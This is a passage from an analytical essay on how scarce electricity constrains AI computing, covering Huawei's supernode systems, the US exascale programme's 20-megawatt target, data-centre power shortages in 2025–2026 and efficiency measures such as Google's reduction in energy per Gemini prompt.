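Huawei's larger 2026 systems use the same basic approach. According to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*, the Atlas 950 connects up to 8,192 chips and performs up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. It fills about 160 cabinets and covers nearly 1,000 square metres.

By September 2026, Huawei claimed to have deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C and to have put the 950 into commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If 1,000 of these 910C systems were full CloudMatrix 384s, together they would draw about 560 MW, while NVIDIA systems with the same peak speed would need about 240 MW. The difference is large for a single site but small for a national grid. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend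 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei also planned to sell computing on the 950 to customers outside China from 30 November 2026. Those customers may find electricity harder to get.

Huawei expects the next system, the Atlas 960E, to reach the same 8 quintillion operations per second with 4,096 chips, half as many as its predecessor. Halving the chip count improves energy efficiency only if each new chip draws less than twice as much power as the old one. Huawei plans to release the first version of the 960 chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

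Huawei has also reduced the power its optical links need. The 960E places the optical parts close to the processors, so electrical signals travel a shorter distance before they are converted to light. Huawei says that about 5,500 of the new units do the work of 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kW. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* gives 48,000 modules but the same saving.

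The 550 kW saving is about as much power as a whole CloudMatrix 384 uses. At CloudMatrix's 1.46 kW per chip, the new system's 4,096 chips would draw about 6 MW, and the saving would be about 9% of that. The actual share depends on how much power the new chips use.

Huawei made this improvement in a country with plenty of electricity, so a power shortage is unlikely to have been the main reason. Using fewer parts can also reduce failures, and Huawei claims the system will be available 99.8% of the time. The power saving is probably autonomous in Hicks's sense, meaning it was a by-product of work Huawei would have wanted to do anyway.

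Other Chinese companies are building large systems of linked chips. A supplier quoted in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) claims that its version is over 30% more efficient than ordinary servers, because data doesn't have to pass through a slower network to reach another chip. JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times. American companies also build large clusters, though they don't face the same controls.

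### If chips were plentiful and power scarce

A developer in the opposite position, with too little electricity to run all its chips at full speed, could run them all more slowly. The cube approximation suggests large gains from this, but it leaves out the power a system uses regardless of speed.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a chip and its share of the system need 0.4 units of power regardless of speed and another 0.6 at full speed:

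```
power per chip = 0.4 + 0.6 x speed^3
```

The 0.4 is an invented figure. If total power stays fixed, adding chips has the following effect:

| Number of chips | Speed of each chip | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 1.08 |
| 1.67 | 69% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.10 |

Output peaks at about 16% above the starting level. After that, each new chip's fixed power use is greater than the power the developer saves by slowing the others, so adding chips reduces output even if they are free. With no fixed power use, doubling the number of chips would have raised output by 59%.

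Buying chips for this purpose would also be expensive. Epoch AI's rough ratio is 10 spent on chips for every 1 spent on power. On that scale, the first 20% of extra chips costs 2 and raises output by 0.077, which works out to about 26 per unit of additional output. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a unit of output under the cap earned only 22. The method makes more sense for a developer that already owns spare chips, perhaps because its power connection arrived late.

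As long as Huawei can obtain chips and electricity, it can keep adding CloudMatrix systems. Each one adds its full computing speed, and the extra power costs relatively little. A developer short of power has no equally good way to use more chips, because every chip needs electricity. A power cap should therefore give developers a stronger incentive to find more efficient hardware and algorithms than Huawei had, although the research may be harder.

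Such a developer would also choose its hardware differently. It would replace inefficient chips early and avoid long optical links where shorter copper ones would do, even if that limited how many chips could work closely together. On SemiAnalysis's estimates, 100 MW of computing equipment could power about 179 CloudMatrix systems or 690 of NVIDIA's:

| With 100 MW of power | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
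| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 69,000 | 50,000 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 54 quintillion | 124 quintillion |

An international agreement that gave American and Chinese developers equal amounts of electricity would leave the Chinese developers with less than half as much computing capacity as the Americans, as long as they relied on systems like CloudMatrix.

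## Supercomputers designed to a 20-megawatt limit

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories own some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers. Around 2008, the department began planning for an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion (10^18) operations a second, or one exaflop. It wanted the machine to draw no more than about 20 MW. Chip companies knew the limit years in advance and received public money to help meet it, so they had far more time to prepare than an AI developer facing a sudden shortage would have.

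### Where the 20 megawatts came from

In 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked the computer scientist Peter Kogge to lead a study of what it would take to build an exascale computer by 2015. Kogge (2011) recalls in *The Tops in Flops* that DARPA wanted the machine to fit within 20 MW and 500 racks. Al Geist, a chief technology officer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says the Department of Energy challenged chip companies to meet the 20 MW limit. Both accounts are probably right, since the limit already appears in Kogge's 2009 slides, *Exascale Computing*, and *Exascale Research* (2011) reports that the department had since announced its own goal of a 20 MW exascale machine in 2018.

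The limit came from budgets rather than a lack of electricity. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that Oak Ridge had over 100 MW available at roughly $1 per watt per year, so a 20 MW machine would cost about $20 million a year to power. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* assumes that the hardware should cost less than $200 million. Over five years, electricity would make up a third of the combined cost of hardware and power, compared with 7% of annual costs in Epoch AI's model of an AI data centre, so the laboratories had good reason to save power even at ordinary prices.

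### What Kogge's group expected

Kogge's group published its study in 2008. *The Tops in Flops* and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) give several estimates of the power an exascale computer would need.

| Design | Power for one exaflop |
| --- | --- |
| 100 copies of Blue Waters, a machine then under construction | 1,500 MW |
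| Technology available in 2008 | Over 600 MW |
| Stripped-down machine with technology expected in 2015 | Over 150 MW |
| New design by Kogge's group | 67 MW |
| The same design, according to a later study | About 500 MW |
| The limit | 20 MW |

The limit allows very little energy for each operation:

```
20 million watts / 10^18 operations per second = 20 picojoules per operation
```

The arithmetic circuits of the time used about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, which Kogge expected to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade. That would have been low enough, but moving data takes much more energy than computing with it. Each operation needs two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so the machine has to move almost 200 bits, often several times. Kogge estimated that, including data movement, a conventional design would use at least 1,000 picojoules per operation, or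 1,000 MW for the whole machine.

Bill Dally, then at Stanford and later NVIDIA's chief scientist, did most of the work on the new design. It put 742 simple processor cores on each chip, ran them at about half the usual voltage and attached memory chips directly to each processor. Even on optimistic assumptions about how often data would be close at hand, it needed more than three times the 20-megawatt limit. It also had 166 million cores, at a time when real programs typically ran at only 5–10% of a computer's maximum speed.

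In 2008, Kogge concluded that a practical exascale machine could not be built by 2015. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, still concluded in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) that reaching exascale would take more than gradually refining existing technology.

### Contracts with chip companies

Richards and Campbell (2010) write in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* that the study and its companion studies shaped a new DARPA-funded research programme. The programme aimed to fit a thousandth of an exaflop into a single rack drawing no more than 57 kW.

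The Department of Energy began two programmes of its own in 2012, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. FastForward paid makers of processors, memory and storage to reduce power use and failures. DesignForward dealt mainly with companies that assemble whole systems, and Berkeley Lab reports that it awarded $25.4 million to AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA. PathForward followed in 2017, with $258 million over three years for the same five companies and HPE. The companies had to pay at least 40% of the research costs, which brought the total to at least $430 million, according to *DOE Shells Out $258 Million to Six Vendors to Develop Exascale Hardware* (Feldman, 2017). Geist puts the department's spending on this kind of research at more than $300 million over eight years, a figure that probably covers all three programmes.

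PathForward gave each company an average of about $14 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Intel or IBM spent on research. The department spent more on software. Its Exascale Computing Project was, by its own account, a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort, largely to prepare programs for the new machines (Exascale Computing Project, 2024).

The most important change in hardware, the move to GPUs, had little to do with these contracts. Oak Ridge had planned to build its Titan supercomputer around an Intel chip, but Intel cancelled the chip. The laboratory's engineers then turned to GPUs, which at the time mostly drew images for computer games. Oak Ridge's *The Journey to Frontier* describes this solution as coming about "almost by accident". Titan started running in 2012, the same year as FastForward, so that programme can't have produced Titan's NVIDIA GPUs. In Scientific Computing's *Power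 a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, Dally rated GPUs three to five times as energy-efficient as conventional processors.

The work on memory followed the study more closely. Kogge's 2009 slides had recommended stacking memory chips and placing them near the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that eventually reached exascale, has stacked memory attached directly to its GPUs, which moves data about ten times as fast as before. But Frontier is very different from Dally's design, with 74 cabinets instead of 583 racks. It has about 9,400 nodes, each with one conventional processor and four GPUs. Geist said afterwards that getting to exascale "turned out to be very incremental steps".

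### Frontier arrives four years late

In May 2022, Frontier ran the standard supercomputer benchmark, which solves a very large system of equations, at 1.1 exaflops. It drew about 21 MW, or 19 MW per exaflop, and performed about 52 billion operations per joule. (*The Journey to Frontier* gives 62 billion, which is close to the result for a small test version of the machine.) Frontier slightly exceeded 20 MW in total but met the target for power per exaflop.

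The department had first aimed for 2018. By 2014, chip researchers at NVIDIA were working toward 2020, and in 2017 the department promised a machine by 2021. Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee had guessed more accurately in *DOE documents challenges in reaching the level of exascale computing* (2014), where he expected the United States to reach exascale around 2022.

Technology caused only part of the delay. The department's full exascale programme did not start until 2016, and during the pandemic Frontier's builders had to search the world for about 150 missing parts. Frontier also cost $600 million, three times the limit set in *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*. The laboratories came close to their power limit by spending more on hardware and waiting longer. An AI developer under a power cap would find a four-year wait much harder to accept if its rivals had more electricity.

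Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the speed and power use of all five exascale machines on the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers. Each machine's efficiency is its speed divided by its power use.

| Machine | Speed (exaflops) | Power (MW) | MW per exaflop | Operations per joule (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
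| LineShine, China | 2.20 | 42.2 | 19.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.81 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 61 |
| Frontier, US | 1.35 | 24.6 | 18.2 | 55 |
| Aurora, US | 1.01 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.00 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 63 |

Aurora, which uses Intel chips, needs almost twice the target power per exaflop, even though Intel received money from DesignForward and PathForward. Argonne National Laboratory runs it anyway, so the limit was not binding. LineShine meets the target with Chinese processors and no GPUs. Its designers were not part of the American programme, but they had four more years than Frontier's designers and could learn from others' published work.

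### Efficiency before and after the limit

If the limit sped up research, supercomputer efficiency should have risen faster after 2008. According to Kogge, ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, performed 1.8 trillion operations a second on 800 kW. Jaguar, Oak Ridge's main machine in 2009, performed 328 million operations per joule. Jaguar is a reasonable dividing line because it was already running a year after the study came out.

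| Period | Operations per joule at start and end | Total gain | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCI Red (1997) to Jaguar (2009) | 2.25 million to 328 million | 146-fold | 51% |
| Jaguar (2009) to Frontier (2022) | 328 million to 52 billion | 159-fold | 48% |
| Frontier (2022) to JUPITER Booster (2025) | 52 billion to 63 billion | 1.2-fold | 7% |

The rate of efficiency improvement hardly changed. Extending the 1997–2009 trend from Jaguar gives 50 billion operations per joule, enough for an exaflop at 20 MW, in about 2021, within a year of when it was reached. The comparison is crude because it uses only a few machines, and because ASCI Red's figure is based on theoretical peak speed while the others are based on measured performance. Using measured performance for ASCI Red as well would make the earlier rate slightly faster and further weaken the case that improvement sped up.

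The old rate of improvement arguably could not have continued without special effort. For decades, engineers had made transistors smaller and faster without overheating chips, but this stopped working in about 2005, when clock speeds levelled off near 3 gigahertz. Kogge expected progress in all kinds of computers to slow as a result, and Dally thought ordinary improvements in chip manufacturing would make chips only about four times as efficient. In 2014, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated that exascale still required more than a 20-fold gain, and expected it to come from chip architecture and circuit design as well as manufacturing. If so, the limit and its contracts may have helped maintain the old rate.

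But overheating was a problem for everyone who sold chips. Makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers also wanted more computing per watt, and would have paid for it even if no laboratory had set a 20 MW limit. The switch to GPUs drew on years of work on chips for gamers. Even if that switch accounts for a fivefold gain in efficiency, a further 32-fold gain between Jaguar and Frontier came from elsewhere, much of it probably from better manufacturing and later generations of chips that companies also sold to other customers.

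Public money could still have helped particular technologies. In the Exascale Computing Project's *PathForward Vendors Weigh In on Funding Announcement*, IBM said the programme would help it develop energy-efficient systems sooner, though a company that has just received a grant is likely to say this. The companies also had to share the costs, which suggests that they expected commercial benefits and might have done some of the work without a grant.

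There is better evidence that the laboratories influenced the direction of research. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which games and AI mostly do without. Supercomputer buyers paid chip designers to make GPUs good at it, which gamers would not have done. In recent years, as AI developers became the largest customers, chip design seems to have shifted toward their needs and away from those of the laboratories.

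The top efficiency on the Green500, which ranks the TOP500 machines by energy efficiency on the same 64-bit benchmark, has barely risen since 2024. The second-placed machine in November 2024 reached 70.9 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2024). The leader in the June list, KAIROS in France, reached 73.3 billion (TOP500, 2026), and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) still has it in first place in November. The Next Platform had predicted 100 billion for machines built in 2024 and 135 billion for those built in 2026, in a forecast it called pessimistic.

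, 100 billion for machines built in 2024 and 135 billion for those built in 2026.

The Green500 probably understates recent progress in chips. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), and ITPro blames AI companies for buying up the components. Some newer NVIDIA chips are also worse at 64-bit arithmetic than their predecessors. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Chip designers still had ways to save energy after Frontier, but they put more of their effort into the low-precision arithmetic that their biggest customers wanted.

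### A target with years of notice

The laboratories' suppliers had about ten years between the first FastForward contracts and Frontier's record. The purchase alone took more than five years. Rogers's *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?* dates Oak Ridge's draft request to December 2017 and full operation to March 2023. The request set out the electrical limits, so work on the building could begin in 2018.

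A developer that suddenly could no longer get more power would have none of this preparation, and for the first few years it could buy only existing chip designs. An industry-wide cap announced long in advance would be more like the exascale limit. It would probably affect chip design more than that limit did, because AI developers buy far more chips than the laboratories do.

### From the laboratories to other buyers

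The Department of Energy funded research at companies that sell to many customers, and did not reserve the resulting chips for itself. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists the same AMD GPU in Frontier and in HPC6, which is owned by the Italian energy company Eni. HPC7 uses the same processor as El Capitan. Nine of the ten most efficient machines in June 2026 were outside the United States, one of them at Samsung, and all ten used NVIDIA or AMD chips. Any buyer permitted by US export rules could order such chips without having contributed to the research, although it still needed the money to replace its older ones.

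## AI data centres short of power since 2025

The national laboratories knew their 20-megawatt target about a decade before Frontier came close to meeting it. AI developers in the United States have had far less warning of their power shortage, because electricity demand there barely grew for about 25 years before the AI boom. Utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", says Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies. The insurance broker Howden estimates that the power going to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% (cited in Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

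The shortage is more recent than one might infer from these growth rates. Data centres used only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so their 19% growth required new supply equal to about 1% of grid capacity, or half of what was added. If both rates continue, data centres will need almost nine-tenths of each year's new capacity by 2030.

### Whether power is a binding limit yet

Some executives describe power as a tighter limit than chips. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, predicted in 2026 that the industry would soon be making more chips than it could switch on, possibly before the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company could end up with chips that it couldn't plug in.

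Grids and governments are also holding projects back. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what local grids can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech article about Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, mentions that New York has paused state permits for large new sites. In November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told *Fortune* that she expects 50–60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers have planned.

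Morgan Stanley forecasts that US data centres will need 97 GW by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 GW short. Liu (2026) reports in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the gap to 33 GW, about a third of demand. Such forecasts compare plans with supply, and companies often apply for more connections than they will use. The IEA expects that some of the planned capacity will never be built.

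In December 2025, Epoch AI added up several sources of supply and made its more optimistic forecast that power would add months rather than years to construction. It assumed that AI would need 100 GW in the United States by 2030, more than its own range of 30–80 GW. GE Vernova and Siemens planned to build over 200 GW of gas turbines between them by then. Solar installed at the 2024 pace would add another 200 GW, which Epoch AI counts as only 40 GW of data-centre capacity. Flexible use of the existing grid could provide the 76 GW mentioned earlier.

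The turbine figure covers worldwide sales. American customers provided roughly 20–40% of the manufacturers' revenue, and the same share of 200 GW would be 40–80 GW. Grid planners would count on about 80% of that at peak times, which leaves 32–64 GW. Solar power and flexible use would still bring the total to about 150–180 GW, so the forecast holds. But data centres would have to outbid many other customers, and around half of the total would come from flexible use, which nobody has tried on that scale.

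Two later developments count against the forecast. The backlog of turbine orders now reportedly runs into the early 2030s (TechRadar, *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators*). Money was also clearly not enough in New Mexico, where regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large data centre. In September 2026, the cloud company Oracle formally notified the site's developer that it would delay payments if the site did not open on schedule in 2028. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that the site was supposed to provide computing power for OpenAI.

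But large AI sites have kept growing fast. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that 93 sites tracked by the IEA grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. The IEA also lists shortages of memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, and a developer that can't get enough chips has no use for more power. As of November 2026, power seems to be holding back particular projects, often for a year or more, but not the industry as a whole.

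### What another megawatt is worth

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, estimates that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue, according to Liu's Xinhua article. This is $40 million per megawatt a year, nearly five times the cost of a megawatt of computing equipment in Epoch AI's model. NVIDIA sells equipment for such sites, so Huang has an interest in making delays look expensive.

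Anthropic's accounts suggest a lower value. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and spending of $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar spent. At the same ratio, an extra megawatt costing $8.5 million a year would bring in about $15.5 million. Everything except electricity costs $7.9 million, so the developer could pay up to $7.6 million for the power, about 13 times its cost in Epoch AI's model.

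This figure is only an average, and an extra megawatt might earn less than existing ones. The revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses. Still, the figure is close to the shadow price of 12 in the illustrative calculation, which assumed that output under a cap would earn twice its cost. At that value, a developer should be willing to pay for almost any source of electricity it can get quickly.

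### Buying generators and places in the queue

Anthropic reportedly paid about $3.4 billion in late September 2026 for orders of gas-fired generators with a total capacity of 1.7 GW. Hong (2026) describes this as the largest direct investment in generating equipment by an AI company, in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The *Financial Times* reported the deal, but Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*).

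The generators cost $2 million per megawatt, including help with installation. In Epoch AI's model, a site draws up to 1.4 MW for each megawatt of computing equipment, so the generators would cost about $2.8 million per megawatt of equipment. Spread over ten years, this is $280,000 a year before interest and fuel, or about 3% of the yearly cost of owning and running the equipment. The purchase is small for a company with around $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

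Anthropic took over generator orders that a Texas supplier, OnePWR Solutions, had placed with Caterpillar, rather than buying newly designed generators or paying for a new factory. This moves Anthropic up the queue but may make other buyers wait longer, so a developer can escape a shortage this way even if the industry as a whole can't.

The generators should become available over the next two years, so they won't relieve a shortage in the meantime. They also wouldn't supply enough power for the company's plans for long. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* projected that developing a single advanced model would take a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028.

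Other developers have turned to equipment they can install quickly. xAI has installed eight generators made from aircraft engines at its site in Mississippi, according to Liu. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at Rystad Energy, says the priority is to get power quickly, whatever the cost or efficiency. Because of the shortage, some developers are choosing simpler turbines that waste more fuel and pollute more than standard ones.

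Developers can also reserve sites before they commit to chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes leasing data-centre capacity separately from the chips. Data centres take longer to arrange but cost less than the chips, so Anthropic can "secure data center capacity early" and decide on the chips later. This reduces the risk of owning chips that it can't switch on. It also reduces the pressure to save electricity quickly, because a developer that hasn't yet bought its chips loses less when the power arrives late.

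Anthropic warns that only some jurisdictions allow on-site generation and that data centres will compete for the same gas and pipelines. TechRadar cites analysts who expect gas prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030. Higher gas prices, like higher electricity prices, would hurt a developer much less than having no power, but a developer without a pipeline or a permit couldn't use the generators at all.

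### Using less power at peak times

Power companies build grids for the hours of highest demand, such as hot afternoons when many people run air conditioning. Much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its power use during peak hours can therefore connect without waiting for new power plants or lines.

Epoch AI's figure of 76 GW assumes that data centres give up 0.25% of their electricity over a year, which equals 22 hours at full power. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours, during which the average site would lose about a quarter of its power. Giving up 1% would make room for 126 GW. If accepting cuts lets a developer connect a year earlier, the developer gains a year of output and loses about 0.25% a year, so even much larger cuts would be worthwhile.

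A data centre can reduce its load by pausing training, sending users' requests to another region or slowing its chips. Training software already saves its progress regularly because large runs have to restart when chips fail. Google has agreed to reduce its load at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. Emerald AI, a start-up in which NVIDIA has invested, makes software for reducing data centres' load. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to cut its data centres' power use at peak times.

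Some data-centre owners have resisted making these cuts compulsory. PJM, the grid operator, proposed letting owners avoid certain charges if they accepted cuts in emergencies, but would have forced them to take part if too few volunteered. The owners objected that existing customers would not have to take part. Epoch AI warns that it's hard to predict how the approach would work at close to 100 GW.

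Shifting work to hours of low electricity demand does little for efficiency, because a paused training run still needs about the same amount of energy. It also wouldn't help under a cap that applied at all hours. Developers would then have no alternative supply, unlike the British mills that turned to Indian cotton when the American Civil War cut their supply from the US.

### Getting more computing from each megawatt

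A site that can't get more power, or has to wait for it, can do more with the supply it has. Most of the methods are at least partly familiar, and their gains range from a few percent to perhaps a third.

NVIDIA claims that a 500 MW site can hold up to 30% more GPUs if they run at lower power, but output would grow by less than that because each chip would run more slowly. If 30% more chips share the same electricity, each gets 77% as much. Under the cube approximation, the site's total output would then rise by 19%. If 40% of each chip's power doesn't depend on its speed, as in the example in the previous section on Huawei, the gain would be only about 11%.

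The extra chips may cost more than the added output brings in. If the chips for one unit of output cost 10 and the power costs 1, 30% more chips cost 3. Each additional unit of output costs about 16 with the larger gain and 28 with the smaller one. In the illustrative calculation, an extra unit brought in 22 under the cap, so the method could make or lose money depending on how much of a chip's power is fixed.

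Operators can sometimes add chips without slowing them much. They usually leave a margin so that the site stays within its power limit even if every chip draws its maximum at once, which rarely happens. An operator can use some of this margin for more chips if it has software that slows them quickly when total power draw approaches the limit.

Slowing only the chips that would otherwise wait is cheaper, because it needs no extra chips. Large training runs often split a model into stages on different chips, and the slowest stage sets the pace. Suppose that one stage takes a second and three others take 0.8 seconds. The three faster stages can run at 80% speed and finish at the same time as the slowest one. If 40% of a chip's power is fixed, this saves about 14% of the electricity with no loss of output:

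```
before = 1 + 3 x (0.8 x 1.0 + 0.2 x 0.4)      = 3.64

after  = 1 + 3 x (0.4 + 0.6 x 0.8^3)          = 3.12
```

ML.ENERGY, a research group that measures the energy use of AI models, built a training system called Perseus on this principle. The group reported energy savings of up to 30% without slower training. The largest savings probably come from runs whose stages take very different amounts of time, since a run with equal stages has no waiting to remove. The software saves money at ordinary electricity prices, but a cap on a site's power would make it much more valuable, because the site could use the saved electricity to run more chips.

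Lower-precision arithmetic saves both electricity and chip time. Google runs Gemini with low-precision number formats, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers in training.

Data centres also lose electricity before it reaches the chips. NVIDIA estimates that about 30% of the power flowing into them isn't used for AI, which is close to the cooling and power-conversion losses in Epoch AI's model. A study by NVIDIA and the power-equipment maker Vertiv, cited by the Los Angeles Times, found that liquid cooling could make a data centre 15% more energy-efficient. Both companies sell equipment for liquid-cooled sites, so the finding isn't independent.

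The gain depends on how efficient the site already was. Google, with its 9% overhead, has little left to gain from better cooling and power conversion outside the servers. Liquid cooling can save a little more by replacing the fans inside the servers, whose electricity is counted in the computing equipment's use and not in the 9%.

Power arrives at about 34,500 volts, and chips need about 12. Each conversion between voltages loses some energy as heat. The industry is developing systems that carry direct current at 800 volts, which reduces the number of conversions and the current in the cables. For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the heat lost in a given cable by three-quarters. Tony Harvey of the research firm Gartner attributes about a third of total power losses to distribution and expects the new systems to reduce this to less than 1%. If he means 1% of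 a site's power, and if NVIDIA's figure of 30% for total losses is right, the share left for computing would rise from 70% to about 79%. A site could then run about 13% more computing equipment on the same power.

Power smoothing lets a data centre run more chips on the same grid connection, though it doesn't save much energy. Thousands of chips in a training run tend to compute and wait together, so the site's power draw can jump within seconds. Using the earlier invented figures of 700 watts for a computing chip and 300 for a waiting one, the draw of 100,000 chips would swing between 70 MW and 30 MW, and would average 50 MW if they spent half their time in each state. Batteries or capacitors could store energy during the waits and release it during the peaks, so a 70 MW connection could serve up to 140,000 chips instead of 100,000, ignoring storage losses.

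An operator can also smooth demand by giving waiting chips pointless calculations, but this wastes energy and frees no power for more chips. DeepSeek's method of overlapping communication with computation removes many of the waits. A developer short of power would normally prefer overlap, then storage, and use pointless calculations only if the grid operator complained about swings in demand. If a government limited a site's total energy over a year instead of its peak power, smoothing would not help.

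### Google's 33-fold reduction

The largest reported efficiency gain of the period is Google's 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini text prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues measured power in Google's own data centres as people used the service, which is much better evidence than a calculation from chip specifications. In May 2025, the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

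| Use of electricity | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

The study leaves out training, data storage, external networks and users' own devices. Counting only the AI chips at Google's most efficient data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours. Comparing published estimates for different companies is therefore of little use unless they include the same equipment.

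Google also didn't measure each prompt separately to find the median. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app and ranked the models by that average. The reported median is the average for the model that handled the middle prompt in that ranking.

This method can produce a sudden drop when users' prompts move to a smaller model. Suppose a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.3. If the large model handles 60% of prompts, the median is 5 watt-hours. If its share falls to 40%, the median becomes 0.3 watt-hours, a 17-fold reduction, even though neither model has become more efficient. The mean falls only 30%, from 3.12 to 2.18 watt-hours. Google doesn't publish how prompts moved between its models, so it's hard to tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from such a shift.

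Google's starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies that its median prompt used about 7.9 in May 2024. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a typical ChatGPT prompt used about 0.3, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 a few months later. The three companies' figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that some of Google's gain could have come from catching up with OpenAI.

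Google's factor of 23 for model improvements accounts for about 90% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up. Better use of machines, a factor of 1.4, accounts for most of the rest. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, which trains a small model to give answers similar to a large one's. Google also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This takes less work than having the large model produce each token in turn.

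There is no separate factor for hardware, although Google lists its custom chips among the reasons for the gain. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. That is about 43% more each year, which is close to the industry's usual rate. If the factor of 23 includes a year of hardware progress at that rate, the models themselves would account for a factor of about 16.

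Nothing in the study suggests that scarce power drove this work. Elsworth and colleagues present it as a way to reduce AI's environmental impact, and propose the measurements partly to encourage further savings. Their results also show that savings in electricity closely followed savings in machine time. Emissions from sources such as manufacturing the equipment fell 36-fold per prompt, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. A company with unlimited electricity that wanted to buy fewer chips would have had good reason to make almost all the same changes.

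### Power and the labs' research priorities

Anthropic's published responses to the power shortage are mostly about supply. It has reportedly bought generators, reserves data centres early and has promised to use less power at peak times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes access to electricity as a limit on expansion in several markets in its amended prospectus. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every plausible risk, so the warning alone doesn't show that the shortage has changed Anthropic's research.

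NVIDIA is more explicit about efficiency. Dion Harris, one of its senior directors, described a constant search for "every ounce of efficiency" within a fixed amount of power. But NVIDIA designs chips for customers who are short of power, and its engineers were improving energy efficiency well before the shortage. The same Los Angeles Times article mentions that Google and other large cloud companies are trying to make their AI models use less energy, but it doesn't link this to a lack of power.

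The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* comes closer to the induced-innovation hypothesis, with a claim that the shortage of "power and servers" is producing new technology in energy and computing. The claim combines two shortages that have different effects, and it gives no examples of a lab changing its research. A custom chip could save electricity, but a company might want one only to pay NVIDIA less.

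None of this is evidence that an AI lab has moved researchers or computing power to efficiency research because it couldn't get enough electricity. Labs rarely publish how they divide staff and computing power between projects, so a lab could have made this change without outsiders noticing. It would be useful evidence if a lab expanded its efficiency team soon after a power connection was delayed, while similar labs with enough power did not.

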